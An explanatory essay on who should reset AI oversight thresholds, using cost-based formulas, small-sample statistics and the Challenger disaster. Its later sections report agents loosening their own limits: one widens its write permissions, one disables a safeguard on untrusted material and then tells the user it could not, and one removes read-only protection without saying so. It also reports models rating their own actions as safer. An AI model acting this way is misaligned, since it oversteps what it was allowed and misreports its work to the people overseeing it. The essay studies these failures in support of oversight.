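# Independent review of changes to AI oversight thresholds

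## What is an oversight threshold, and what does resetting it involve?

An oversight threshold is the risk level above which an AI agent's action, or an AI developer's release of a new model, must wait for review. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools to do things such as read email, query a database or move money. People cannot check everything an agent does, so they pick a risk level and check what lies above it. Eventually they learn from experience that the level was too high or too low, and somebody resets it. Under independent review, a person, body or AI system with no stake in the agent's or the developer's performance judges that reset.

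For example, an AI agent might pay a company's suppliers by matching each invoice to an order and sending the money. A separate program gives every payment a risk score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as a bank account the company has never paid before or an amount that does not match the order. If the company sets the threshold at 30, payments that score below 30 go out at once, and the rest wait for a clerk to approve or refuse them. Raising the threshold to 50 would loosen oversight by sending fewer payments to the clerk, and lowering it to 10 would tighten oversight by sending more.

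The arrangement can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful payment that goes through, and a false positive is a harmless one that the system stops. With a given scoring program, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measured error rates for a classifier that decides which of a coding agent's commands to block. Its first stage, which Anthropic tuned to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. Together, the two stages stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 dangerous actions, compared with a sample of 10,000 harmless ones. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

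### Working out where the threshold should be

Suppose that a review costs c, that a harmful payment costs L if it goes through, and that the clerk catches every harmful payment that reaches the desk. Let p be the chance that a given payment is harmful. Sending it to the clerk costs c, whatever the payment turns out to be. Letting it go costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pL. Review is the cheaper course when pL is greater than c, so it pays when p exceeds

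p* = c / L

With c = $5 and L = $10,000, p* is 0.05%, or one payment in 2,000. Reviewing 2,000 payments costs $10,000, as much as the one harmful payment among them would have cost.

So the clerk should review payments that are almost certainly fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about banks, which can rationally refuse a large card transaction that is probably legitimate. Elkan's general formula has four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, and reduces to c / L when a review costs the same for good and bad payments and letting a good one through costs nothing. *The threshold model revisited* describes a similar model from medicine, by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor treats once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating are equally good.

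L varies between payments. If the company could lose the whole sum, p* is 1% for a $500 payment and 0.005% for a $100,000 one, so a single cut-off will be wrong for one or the other. A coarse remedy is to sort actions by the damage they could do. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers, based on an action's impact and whether it can be undone. The agent acts alone in the lowest tier, an operator is notified of actions in the middle tier, and actions in the highest tier wait for approval.

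The company also has to use past cases to turn each score into a probability, because a score of 30 out of 100 does not mean a 30% chance of harm. Small errors in these probabilities matter a great deal at these levels. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derived the same rule from the agent's side. The agent should escalate, meaning hand the decision to a person, when its chance of being right falls below 1 − c / L. They also showed that a constant bias in the agent's estimate of that chance shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias. For the payments agent, the required certainty is 99.95%. If it overestimates its chance of being right by a tenth of a percentage point, payments with up to a 0.15% chance of harm go out unreviewed, which is three times the proper limit of 0.05%.

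The weakest assumption is that the clerk catches every harmful payment. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), on software that reads financial documents, allows for a chance r that an error remains after review. Review is then worth its cost only when p exceeds c / L + r. If instead the clerk catches a fixed share d of harmful payments, the threshold becomes c / (dL), because review can prevent only that share of the loss.

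Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how far d can fall. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the research vendor swapped one approval request for a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. A clerk that careless would raise the threshold in the payments example from 0.05% to about 0.37%. But the testers were working in a mock environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such requests with its classifier, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate for an accounts department.

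In the same study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. If d falls as the queue grows, it depends on the threshold, and tightening the threshold can let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 coding actions and a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the fatigue curve the simulation assumes, and no one has yet fitted that curve to real reviewers of agent actions.

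Payments also depend on one another. If the agent saves a fraudster's bank details in a supplier's record, next month's payment goes to the same account and looks routine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from each unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that go unreviewed. Some review can then be worthwhile even if reviewing any single action would cost more than the harm that action risks on its own.

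All of this requires a value for L, and some harms have no agreed value. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need one. The operator still has to decide what level of risk is tolerable. They then score a set of completed agent runs and choose the largest threshold at which the measured risk, corrected for sample size, stays below that level.

### Why the number has to move

A new model is the most common reason to reset a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models the same kinds of decision, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with a figure for how reliable a prediction was likely to be, and asked each model whether to act on its answer or hand the decision to a person. GPT-5-nano handed over half its decisions when the reliability was 91%, while GPT-5-mini, from the same developer, did so at 53%. Neither a model's size nor its architecture predicted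 the level at which this happened. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore change how many decisions reach a person without changing any setting.

The payments can change as well. Suppose that harmful invoices become five times as common, rising from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, but look the same as before. By Elkan's formula for a changed base rate, a payment that had a 0.02% chance of harm now has a chance of about 0.1%. The costs have not changed, so p* is still 0.05%, but that payment should now go to the clerk, and the cut-off on the 0–100 scale has to be lowered to send it there.

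False alarms are a reason to loosen a threshold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 alarms for every million harmless actions. At $5 each, reviewing those alarms would cost $50,000. A threshold can also become outdated even if the agent hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives as possible causes a failing security control, conditions outside those of the agent's original tests, and a change in how much risk the owner will accept.

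### Recalibration and drift

Recalibration means changing a threshold based on evidence. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe how to do this for software that checks AI agents as they arrange hospital discharges and similar handovers. The threshold first runs in shadow mode, where the system records its verdicts without acting on them. After a few hundred cases, clinicians who did not write the workflow's rules judge a sample weighted towards cases near the threshold. The workflow's owner then chooses a value, weighing needless alerts against misses. The system stores that value with the sample, the reasons, the approver and the date. A new model or set of policies invalidates the threshold, and the process starts again.

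ClinGuard is a proof of concept that has not run in live care, and Wu and colleagues offer "a few hundred" only as a working minimum. The payments agent would need far more, because if each payment carries a 0.05% chance of harm, there is a 61% chance of finding no harmful ones among 1,000. Every false positive reaches the clerk, but unless someone looks for false negatives, they come to light only when a supplier complains or an auditor finds money missing. Jarmak therefore recommends that people check samples of the cases a monitor let through, including the kinds of cases where it is likely to fail.

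Drift changes how much reaches review without anyone having weighed the change, and it can build up from small conveniences. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. Nearly all of them had a rule so broad that it effectively allowed any command, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each user may have had a good reason, but together their exceptions loosened the system considerably.

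Drift can also happen when the threshold doesn't change. If an update to the scoring program lowers its scores, a threshold of 30 lets more payments through than before, even though the settings page looks the same.

### Three decisions, and who makes them

People often confuse three decisions in the payments example. The first is whether a particular invoice goes out, the second is whether the threshold should be 30 or 50, and the third is who may change the threshold, which could be the clerk, the head of accounts, an outside auditor or the agent itself. Arguments about independent review concern the third decision, and getting the first two right does not settle it. A company can have a careful clerk and a well-calculated threshold and still let anyone with a login change the number.

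Wu and colleagues separate three roles. Software with fixed rules evaluates each action, the workflow's owner selects the cut-off within a range the system enforces, and a safety and operations board must approve any change. Some rules can't be changed locally, such as the rule that unresolved uncertainty never counts as approval. Changing those requires approval at the level of the whole institution.

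The overseen party is the agent, team or company whose conduct the threshold limits. A stake is anything a decision-maker gains or loses depending on how well the overseen party performs, whether money, career, reputation or commitment to earlier work. A head of accounts whose bonus depends on paying suppliers on time has a stake in the payments agent, and may put a different value on c or L than the people who would bear the loss.

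The execution context is everything an agent works with during a task: its instructions, conversation, memory, tools, files and credentials. For the payments agent, that includes the invoices, the suppliers' emails and the bank login. It also includes the threshold if that number is stored in a file the agent can edit.

Most evidence about an agent comes from this same context, and the limits already in force shape it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) observes that an agent cannot demonstrate safe handling of a tool it has never been able to use. Similarly, a payments agent whose large transfers always go to the clerk builds up no record of making large transfers alone. The paper's design includes a ceiling on the agent's authority that only a new grant from the user can raise. Nothing produced during the agent's work can raise it, including a good track record.

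AI developers apply the same structure to whole models. A developer's safety framework is a published document stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. The developer's tests of the model replace the risk score. If the results reach the threshold, the developer has to add protections, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) or restrictions on its use. Nine frameworks also set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. A false negative here is a dangerous model released without the safeguards it needed, and a false positive is a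 harmless model that the developer held back or restricted unnecessarily.

The formula is harder to apply to AI because a developer releases only a handful of models a year, nobody has a credible estimate of what a catastrophe would cost, and most of these thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. However, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

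The same three decisions still apply, though: whether a model has crossed the threshold, where the threshold sits, and who may change it. METR found that all twelve frameworks covered their own revision. In California, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That leaves a record of the change and the reasons for it, much as ClinGuard's does for a cut-off, and the developer makes the change itself.

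## Why should the party being overseen not reset its own threshold?

The case against letting an agent or a developer reset its own threshold has four premises, none of which assumes dishonesty. The overseen party usually bears only part of the harm, it keeps the records anyone would use to judge the change, its run of harmless cases is weaker evidence than it seems, and people get used to risks they have survived.

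### Who bears the loss

The payments threshold of c / L, or 0.05%, counts the company's whole loss. Now suppose that the head of accounts pays the clerk out of the department's budget, and the company charges the department only a tenth of any fraud loss. If s is the share of the loss that the decision-maker bears, reviewing a payment saves the decision-maker psL on average and still costs c. The decision-maker therefore prefers the threshold

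p = c / (sL)

With s = 0.1, the threshold is $5 / $1,000, or 0.5%, ten times looser. Not reviewing a payment with a 0.4% chance of harm saves the department $5 and costs it an expected $4, so a manager who follows the budget skips the review. The company as a whole loses an expected $40. The manager has calculated correctly and need not have any bad intention.

AI companies probably have a low s for some of the harms that matter most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Review may also cost companies more than it costs society. A developer that holds back a model for another month of testing can lose sales to a rival, but society loses less because many of those customers still get a model. If delay costs the developer twice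 what it costs society, its preferred threshold doubles again.

Liability and reputation raise s. If a developer expected to pay for all the harm it caused, s would be 1 and its preferred threshold would be the right one. But Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that liability alone does not reduce risk enough, because the injured may not sue and the injurer may not be able to pay. These two problems multiply, so if victims sue for half the harm and the company can pay a fifth of what it owes, s is 0.1. Reputation has a similar weakness, since customers can punish a company only for harm they hear about and can trace to it.

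*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that insolvency limits the liability of even wealthy firms, though only for large catastrophes. A developer with $10 billion in assets that caused $200 billion of damage could pay at most 5% of it. The paper cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability, and evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

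Extra liability may also fail to increase investment in safety. In the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the developer liable gives companies more reason to invest in safety but leaves them with less profit to invest. In one version of the model, the developer charges its business customers higher fees, and nobody's investment in safety changes. Liability is therefore most useful against small, traceable harms like supplier fraud and least useful against catastrophes.

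Some managers will treat the whole loss as their own regardless of how it is budgeted, but outsiders can't observe this. Others will be too careful. A clerk who would lose their job over one missed fraud has a reason to review everything, and an outside reviewer can have the same reason.

### What the record leaves out

The overseen party produces most of the evidence needed to judge a proposed change, and that evidence is incomplete. Suppose the head of accounts wants to raise the threshold from 30 to 50. Some of the payments that scored below 30 may be frauds that nobody has noticed. If the clerk refused a payment that scored above 30 and nobody investigated, the company doesn't know whether the invoice was fraudulent.

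In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much such records can establish about a new threshold. They consider a gate that blocks an agent's actions when the risk scores of those actions are high. A log made under a permissive gate can show what a stricter gate would have done, because an analyst can find the first action the stricter gate would have blocked and end the run there. But a log made under a strict gate doesn't show what would have followed the blocked actions, so judging a looser gate requires similar cases from elsewhere in the log, new runs, or an allowance for the worst case. The evidence is therefore weakest for loosening a threshold, which is the change an overseen party with a small s would want.

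Reviewing even a stricter gate requires a log with the right details, so whoever designs the log decides which questions a reviewer can answer later. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent takes four actions, and the third scores 0.97 against a threshold of 0.94. If the log records only that harm occurred at some point in the run, nobody can tell whether stopping the third action would have prevented it, because the harm might have come with the second action or the fourth. Collecting more runs with the same kind of log does not help. When Zhao and colleagues left out the timing of harm in their tests, the highest harm rate they had to allow for rose by as much as 2.5 times.

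Independence alone does not improve the evidence, because an outside reviewer who reads the same log faces the same gaps. The reviewer also needs new evidence. Zhao and colleagues had a log of 7,200 runs of an agent working in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. From the log alone, they could not decide whether to accept either of two gates that refuse an action and let the agent try something else. They then restored saved copies of the sandbox and reran only the cases that each gate would have interrupted. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many agent calls. They also proved that a uniform random sample of the unresolved cases can be used in place of all of them.

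The payments company could do something similar by checking a random 1% of the unreviewed payments with the suppliers and investigating a random sample of the refusals. The samples must be random because a manager who wants the higher threshold may well pick cases with tidy paperwork. A reviewer with no stake in the result can insist on random sampling and pay for the checks.

### What a clean record can prove

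The usual argument for loosening a threshold is that nothing has gone wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) encourages this reasoning by advising agent developers to use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that agents earn their autonomy. The amount of data needed can be calculated.

Suppose each payment has the same chance p of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that n payments in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that a clean run leaves open, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small p,

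p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a series of operations showed no complications.

By this rule, 300 clean payments exclude only harm rates above 1%, which is twenty times the 0.05% threshold. Supporting the 0.05% threshold takes about 6,000 clean payments. A company that makes 500 payments a month would need a year to collect them, and would have to start over with a new model.

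Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, examined the common rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten clean approvals are consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9%, so they are too few to tell an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. That figure is an upper bound, not the chance that the eleventh action will fail. An operator who would tolerate a 2% failure rate, which they suggest for changes to business logic, needs 149 consecutive clean approvals. In their system a single refusal resets the count to zero, so an agent that really fails 2% of the time would need about 965 approvals to qualify. They concede that this is impractical for rare kinds of action.

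The cases must also resemble the ones the agent would handle alone. Six thousand clean payments that scored below 30 are weak evidence about payments that score between 30 and 50. Human approval can also make a record misleading. If the reviewer was catching the bad cases, Taneja and Weber write, a clean run is "evidence about the reviewer, not about the agent". If the reviewer approved everything without reading it, the record will look perfect even if the agent made mistakes.

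Developers' tests of whole models raise the same questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a 1% harm rate, so AdvBench, a test set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough. By the rule of three, a rate of one in a million requires three million trials. Some published results can't support even the 1% calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that developers reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, which are not independent trials. A "0%" reported without the number of trials does not even establish that the count was zero. The paper picked such results deliberately, so it does not measure how common they are.

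The main statistical objection is that the rule of three leaves out everything known beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should put that knowledge into a prior, a starting estimate that the data then revise. It also warns that a cautious 95% bound can backfire when used in a later decision. The objection is fair, since a company that has paid the same suppliers for ten years knows more than its last 300 payments show.

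With so little data, the prior largely determines the answer. If we assume beforehand that every harm rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, 300 clean payments give an estimated rate of 0.33%, well above the 0.05% threshold. If we start instead from a belief worth 10,000 earlier payments with one fraud among them, the same 300 payments give 0.01%, well below the threshold. If the overseen party may choose the prior, it can usually choose the conclusion, whether or not it notices.

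### How survived risks become normal

The best-known study of a safety limit that loosened with experience is about the space shuttle. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Neither organisation expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and Thiokol responded to such damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable.

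By March 1984 NASA was prepared to accept 0.090 inches of erosion in the space shuttle's O-rings, because a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held in a test. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, although a model had put the maximum possible at 0.070. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches and waived it for six flights in a row. That December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem while Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Commission later asked one of those engineers why, he said he had been asked to do it. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed during the launch of the shuttle Challenger, and all seven crew members died.

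The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. In *System Effects*, she describes how the first decision to fly the shuttle with damage set a precedent, which each safe return seemed to confirm. Some warnings lost their force because an undamaged flight followed. Others looked like freak events, and eventually damage was so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, but the archives showed that the organisation had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure.

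The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejected the comparison. In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces, she writes that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced people that flying was safe. The difference matters for oversight because more honest managers would have solved the problem if the managers had been gambling, whereas on Vaughan's account conscientious people would have done much the same.

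NASA also read too much into a clean record. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had already flown 24 times without such a loss. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and 99.98% if the managers were right. The record was likely under either estimate, so it could not show which was correct.

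Raising a limit as experience accumulates is legitimate recalibration, provided that the evidence includes the cases that could count against the change. On the night before the Challenger launch, which went ahead at 36°F, managers looked only at the temperatures of earlier flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found that O-rings had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. NASA had also loosened its standard for erosion. The original design allowed none, but Feynman found officials claiming a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed.

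Challenger shows how a limit can drift among competent people, but not how often that happens. It is a single case that people studied because it ended in disaster, and nobody has counted the organisations that relaxed a limit and turned out to be right.

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, in an essay that Willison (2025) quoted and endorsed in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger is mainly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Companies let agents act on untrusted text, usually nothing goes wrong, and so they relax or drop human oversight. They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", Rehberger writes. With attackers involved, a clean record is even less informative than it was at NASA, because attackers choose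 when to strike and may wait until the agent can move larger sums. Rehberger is arguing by analogy, but the rapid spread of rules that let Claude Code run any command without asking fits the pattern.

Small increases to a threshold compound quickly. *Normalization of Deviance*, by Security Decision Science, simulates a security team that raises its alert threshold by 10% a month to reduce noise. After a year, the threshold has roughly tripled, and the share of attacks that fall below it has grown from 25% to 89%. The parameters are invented, so only the compounding applies to real teams.

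### Supplying evidence, proposing a change and deciding it

The overseen party usually knows the system best. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists the difference in knowledge between private parties and public authorities as one of four main considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. The head of accounts knows which suppliers change banks every year, and a developer knows its model better than any regulator. A reviewer who ignored what they know would make worse decisions.

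That knowledge is a reason to let the overseen party supply evidence and propose changes, but not a reason to let it decide. The payments agent can report that the clerk approved 98% of the payments scoring between 30 and 40, and the head of accounts can propose a threshold of 40 and explain why. Someone who gains nothing from faster payments can then ask for a random sample, check the arithmetic and accept or reject the proposal.

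The reviewer needs a way to get evidence that the overseen party did not select. NASA had a formal, adversarial review before every launch, and its reviewers still approved the O-rings. Vaughan attributes this to structural secrecy, in which the reviewers depended on the project groups for engineering information and so ended up approving the project's own view. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of the O-rings that warned about low temperatures reached the top level of review as a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests, and its external safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. NASA's attempts to fix these weaknesses after it lost a second shuttle also had problems.

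Separation also costs money, and the legal scholar Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim that nobody should judge their own case a "misleading half-truth". Public law often lets officials judge their own powers, and Vermeule argues that it sometimes should. Whether a threshold needs an independent check depends on what is at risk. Suppose 1,000 payments a month fall between the 0.05% threshold and the department's preferred 0.5%, with an average chance of harm of 0.2%. Leaving them unreviewed costs the company an expected $20,000 a month, while reviewing them would cost $5,000. An independent check on the threshold is worth having if it costs less than the difference of $15,000 a month. For an agent that files meeting notes, where a mistake costs a few dollars, the check probably isn't worth having.

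Independent review is needed even if the agent is well aligned, meaning that its goals match those of the people it works for, and would not abuse the power to reset its own threshold. Incomplete logs and short clean records are problems whatever the agent's motives. After 300 clean payments, even a well-intentioned agent can't know that its harm rate is below 0.05%. Its owner can't yet know that it is well aligned either, because much of the evidence for that comes from the same record. Reviewing a well-aligned agent causes some delay and the occasional mistaken refusal, but if the agent turns out not to be well aligned, review may be the only thing that prevents a large loss.

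A well-aligned agent can also be fooled. Taneja and Weber kept language models out of the part of their system that approves actions, partly because an attacker could write text designed to argue with one. If an agent may raise its own threshold, the sender of a fraudulent invoice can argue for a higher threshold as well as for payment. Experimenters have begun to test whether agents loosen their limits when they get the chance.

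These concerns are weaker when a party tightens its threshold. A party that bears a tenth of the loss has little reason to ask for too much review, and a log from the looser setting can show much of what a stricter one would have stopped. A company could reasonably let the head of accounts lower the threshold immediately and require approval only to raise it. The head of accounts should still tell the reviewer about the change, because a longer queue can make the clerk careless and a temporary tightening leads to a later request to loosen.

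## Do AI agents loosen their own limits?

In the experiments so far, agents have loosened their own limits mostly because someone asked for something a limit prevented. Models also tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own, so their ratings are a poor guide to whether a limit is too strict.

### Agents that can edit their own settings

Some agents run on software that lets them change their own settings, such as which tools they may use. *What May an Agent Change About Itself?* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) studies one such program after an incident in which a user wanted a new file. The agent was not allowed to save anything in that user's home directory. The agent added the directory to its own list of permitted locations and saved the file there. The user had not requested a wider permission, and nothing in the software prevented the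 change.

The program keeps all of an agent's settings in one file and gives the agent a tool that changes them without asking anyone to confirm. Hossain and Mahmud picked out six settings as limits that an agent should not change. These control:

- which directories the agent may write to
- who may send it messages
- the network address where other programs can reach it
- where it looks up the password that those programs must present
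- which commands it may not run
- whether it may make changes after reading untrusted material, such as a web page

The last one is close to an oversight threshold, because switching it off lets through actions that the software would otherwise stop.

Hossain and Mahmud then wrote eighteen requests, all of which gave the agent permission to change its settings. Six were direct and named the change. Six were indirect and described a goal that the agent could reach most easily by changing a protected setting. In one of these, the owner wants to use the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network. The other six were controls, which asked for legitimate changes that should succeed. They ran each request six times on a frontier model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and once on a small model, llama3.2:3b. The table shows how often the frontier model saved a change to a protected setting.

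| Protection | Indirect requests | Direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Instructions naming the six settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Instructions describing the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both sets of instructions (one run) | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Check inside the settings tool | 0 of 71 | 0 of 72 |

With no protection, the model loosened a limit on 25 of 72 requests (35%). In 17 of those cases the user had asked for that change, which an owner may be entitled to make. The other eight are more worrying because the owner may not realise that a limit has changed. The model opened the agent to the whole local network in 5 of 6 runs of the wifi request. It also switched off the safeguard on untrusted material in 6 of the 12 cases where a direct or indirect request targeted that safeguard.

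Written instructions stopped only requests worded in similar terms. Instructions that named the settings stopped every direct request, since those used the same names, but had no effect on requests that described a goal. Instructions that described effects, such as a wider network reach, did the reverse. With both kinds of instructions, the model saved a change in 4 of 36 cases, compared with 12 of 36 without instructions in the same run. In one of those four cases, it switched off the safeguard on untrusted material and then told the user that it couldn't do so.

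The most likely explanation is that the model compared the prohibition with the user's wording rather than with the change it was about to make. One indirect request asked the agent to use a password variable that another program supplied. When the instructions named the forbidden settings, the model still changed the forbidden setting in all six runs, even though it had to type the setting's listed name. Hossain and Mahmud did not examine the model's internal workings, so this explanation is an inference from its behaviour.

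Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, also found that agents' behaviour depended on the wording of the prompt. They gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted the runs in which the agent did more than the user had authorised, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never did this when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it did so in 17.1% of runs when they removed that statement.

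Models also differ in how well they follow a written rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), three models obeyed a regulation at least 90% of the time when the prompt stated it as a command. Others obeyed less often when the wording was softer or the user wanted something that conflicted with the regulation. Stating the penalty for breaking the rule could also reduce compliance, apparently because the model then weighed the penalty against the benefit. A company that relies on written instructions would therefore have to retest them whenever it changes models.

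The check inside the settings tool blocks any forbidden change to the six settings, whatever the conversation contains, because it examines the change itself. Hossain and Mahmud call this check, which limits the agent's authority, a containment floor. Across both models and two versions of the tool, the agent tried to change a protected setting in 65 of 167 cases and never succeeded.

The zero follows from the code, because the tool cannot save a change that it refuses. The 65 attempts are more informative, because they show that the check had something to stop. The same software had earlier passed a safety test with six hostile web pages, in which no model carried out a harmful action. But no model attempted one, so the safeguard had nothing to block and the test was no evidence that it worked. Anyone deciding whether to relax a limit needs both the number of attempts and the number that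 succeeded. A company that saw only the zero might conclude that the check was unnecessary, although agents had triggered it in 39% of cases.

The study covers only two models and one agent, with six wordings of each kind of request, and repeated runs of the same wording are not independent evidence. The controls are also a weak test of whether the check obstructs legitimate changes, because two of the six almost never succeeded even without it. Hossain and Mahmud later ran each request once on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Without the check, Haiku saved a protected change on 5 of 11 requests and Sonnet on 8 of 11. With the check, neither saved any. An agent that can run shell commands can still bypass the check by editing the settings file directly.

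### Compliance or initiative

Hossain and Mahmud describe the changes they observed as compliance rather than initiative, since every indirect change did what the user had literally asked for. In preliminary runs, where the requests gave no permission to change settings, the frontier model changed nothing because the tool's description included an instruction not to act on its own initiative. The incident that prompted the study did not recur either, as the frontier model never widened its own write permission in 24 runs of the request to create a file.

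If agents loosen limits because they comply with requests, making them more loyal would not solve the problem. The settings tool cannot distinguish the owner from a stranger, because both reach the agent as text in a conversation, so a compliant agent might loosen a limit for either.

There is also some evidence that agents loosen their limits on their own initiative. In a separate test, Hossain and Mahmud put an agent in a read-only mode and gave it a tool for switching to a mode with more powers. In 4 of 48 cases, the frontier model used the tool when it should have done nothing. These were its only errors in that part of the test, and it made none when the tool was removed. Hossain and Mahmud consider four errors too few to establish a rate.

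Coding agents provide more examples. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that removed a file's read-only protection, edited the file and never mentioned it, although the project had a policy on protected files. *SNARE* (2026) reports 10,000 runs of harmless tasks in which agents went beyond their authority 19.5% of the time, with the rate varying almost twelvefold between combinations of agent and model. The 19.5% rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the method steered runs towards the scenarios that most often caused trouble. It also includes all kinds of unauthorised action, only some of which loosen a limit.

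### How models rate their own actions

Resetting a threshold requires someone to judge past actions, and the agent that took them is often the easiest judge to use. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 proposed code changes on the code-hosting site GitHub that an AI product had written and the same or another AI product had reviewed. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the code also gave at least one of the reviews.

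In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model rates an action more leniently when it looks like the model's own. In the baseline condition, they put the action in a user's message at the start of a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the second, the same action appeared in the model's previous reply. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. They ran ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks that included fixing software bugs, spotting security flaws and dealing with suspicious emails.

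The bug fixes, or patches, gave the clearest result because automated tests showed which ones worked. Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good patch receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Compared with a new conversation, the ratings of bad patches rose more than those of good ones.

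Some of the other shifts were larger. In one test with insecure code, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the patch appeared as its own. In a simulated leak of confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier paper on the same bias, found that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the experimenters forced them to click it.

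Merely telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. In new conversations, average ratings differed by at most about half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Longer reasoning did not consistently help, but that test covered only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and one task.

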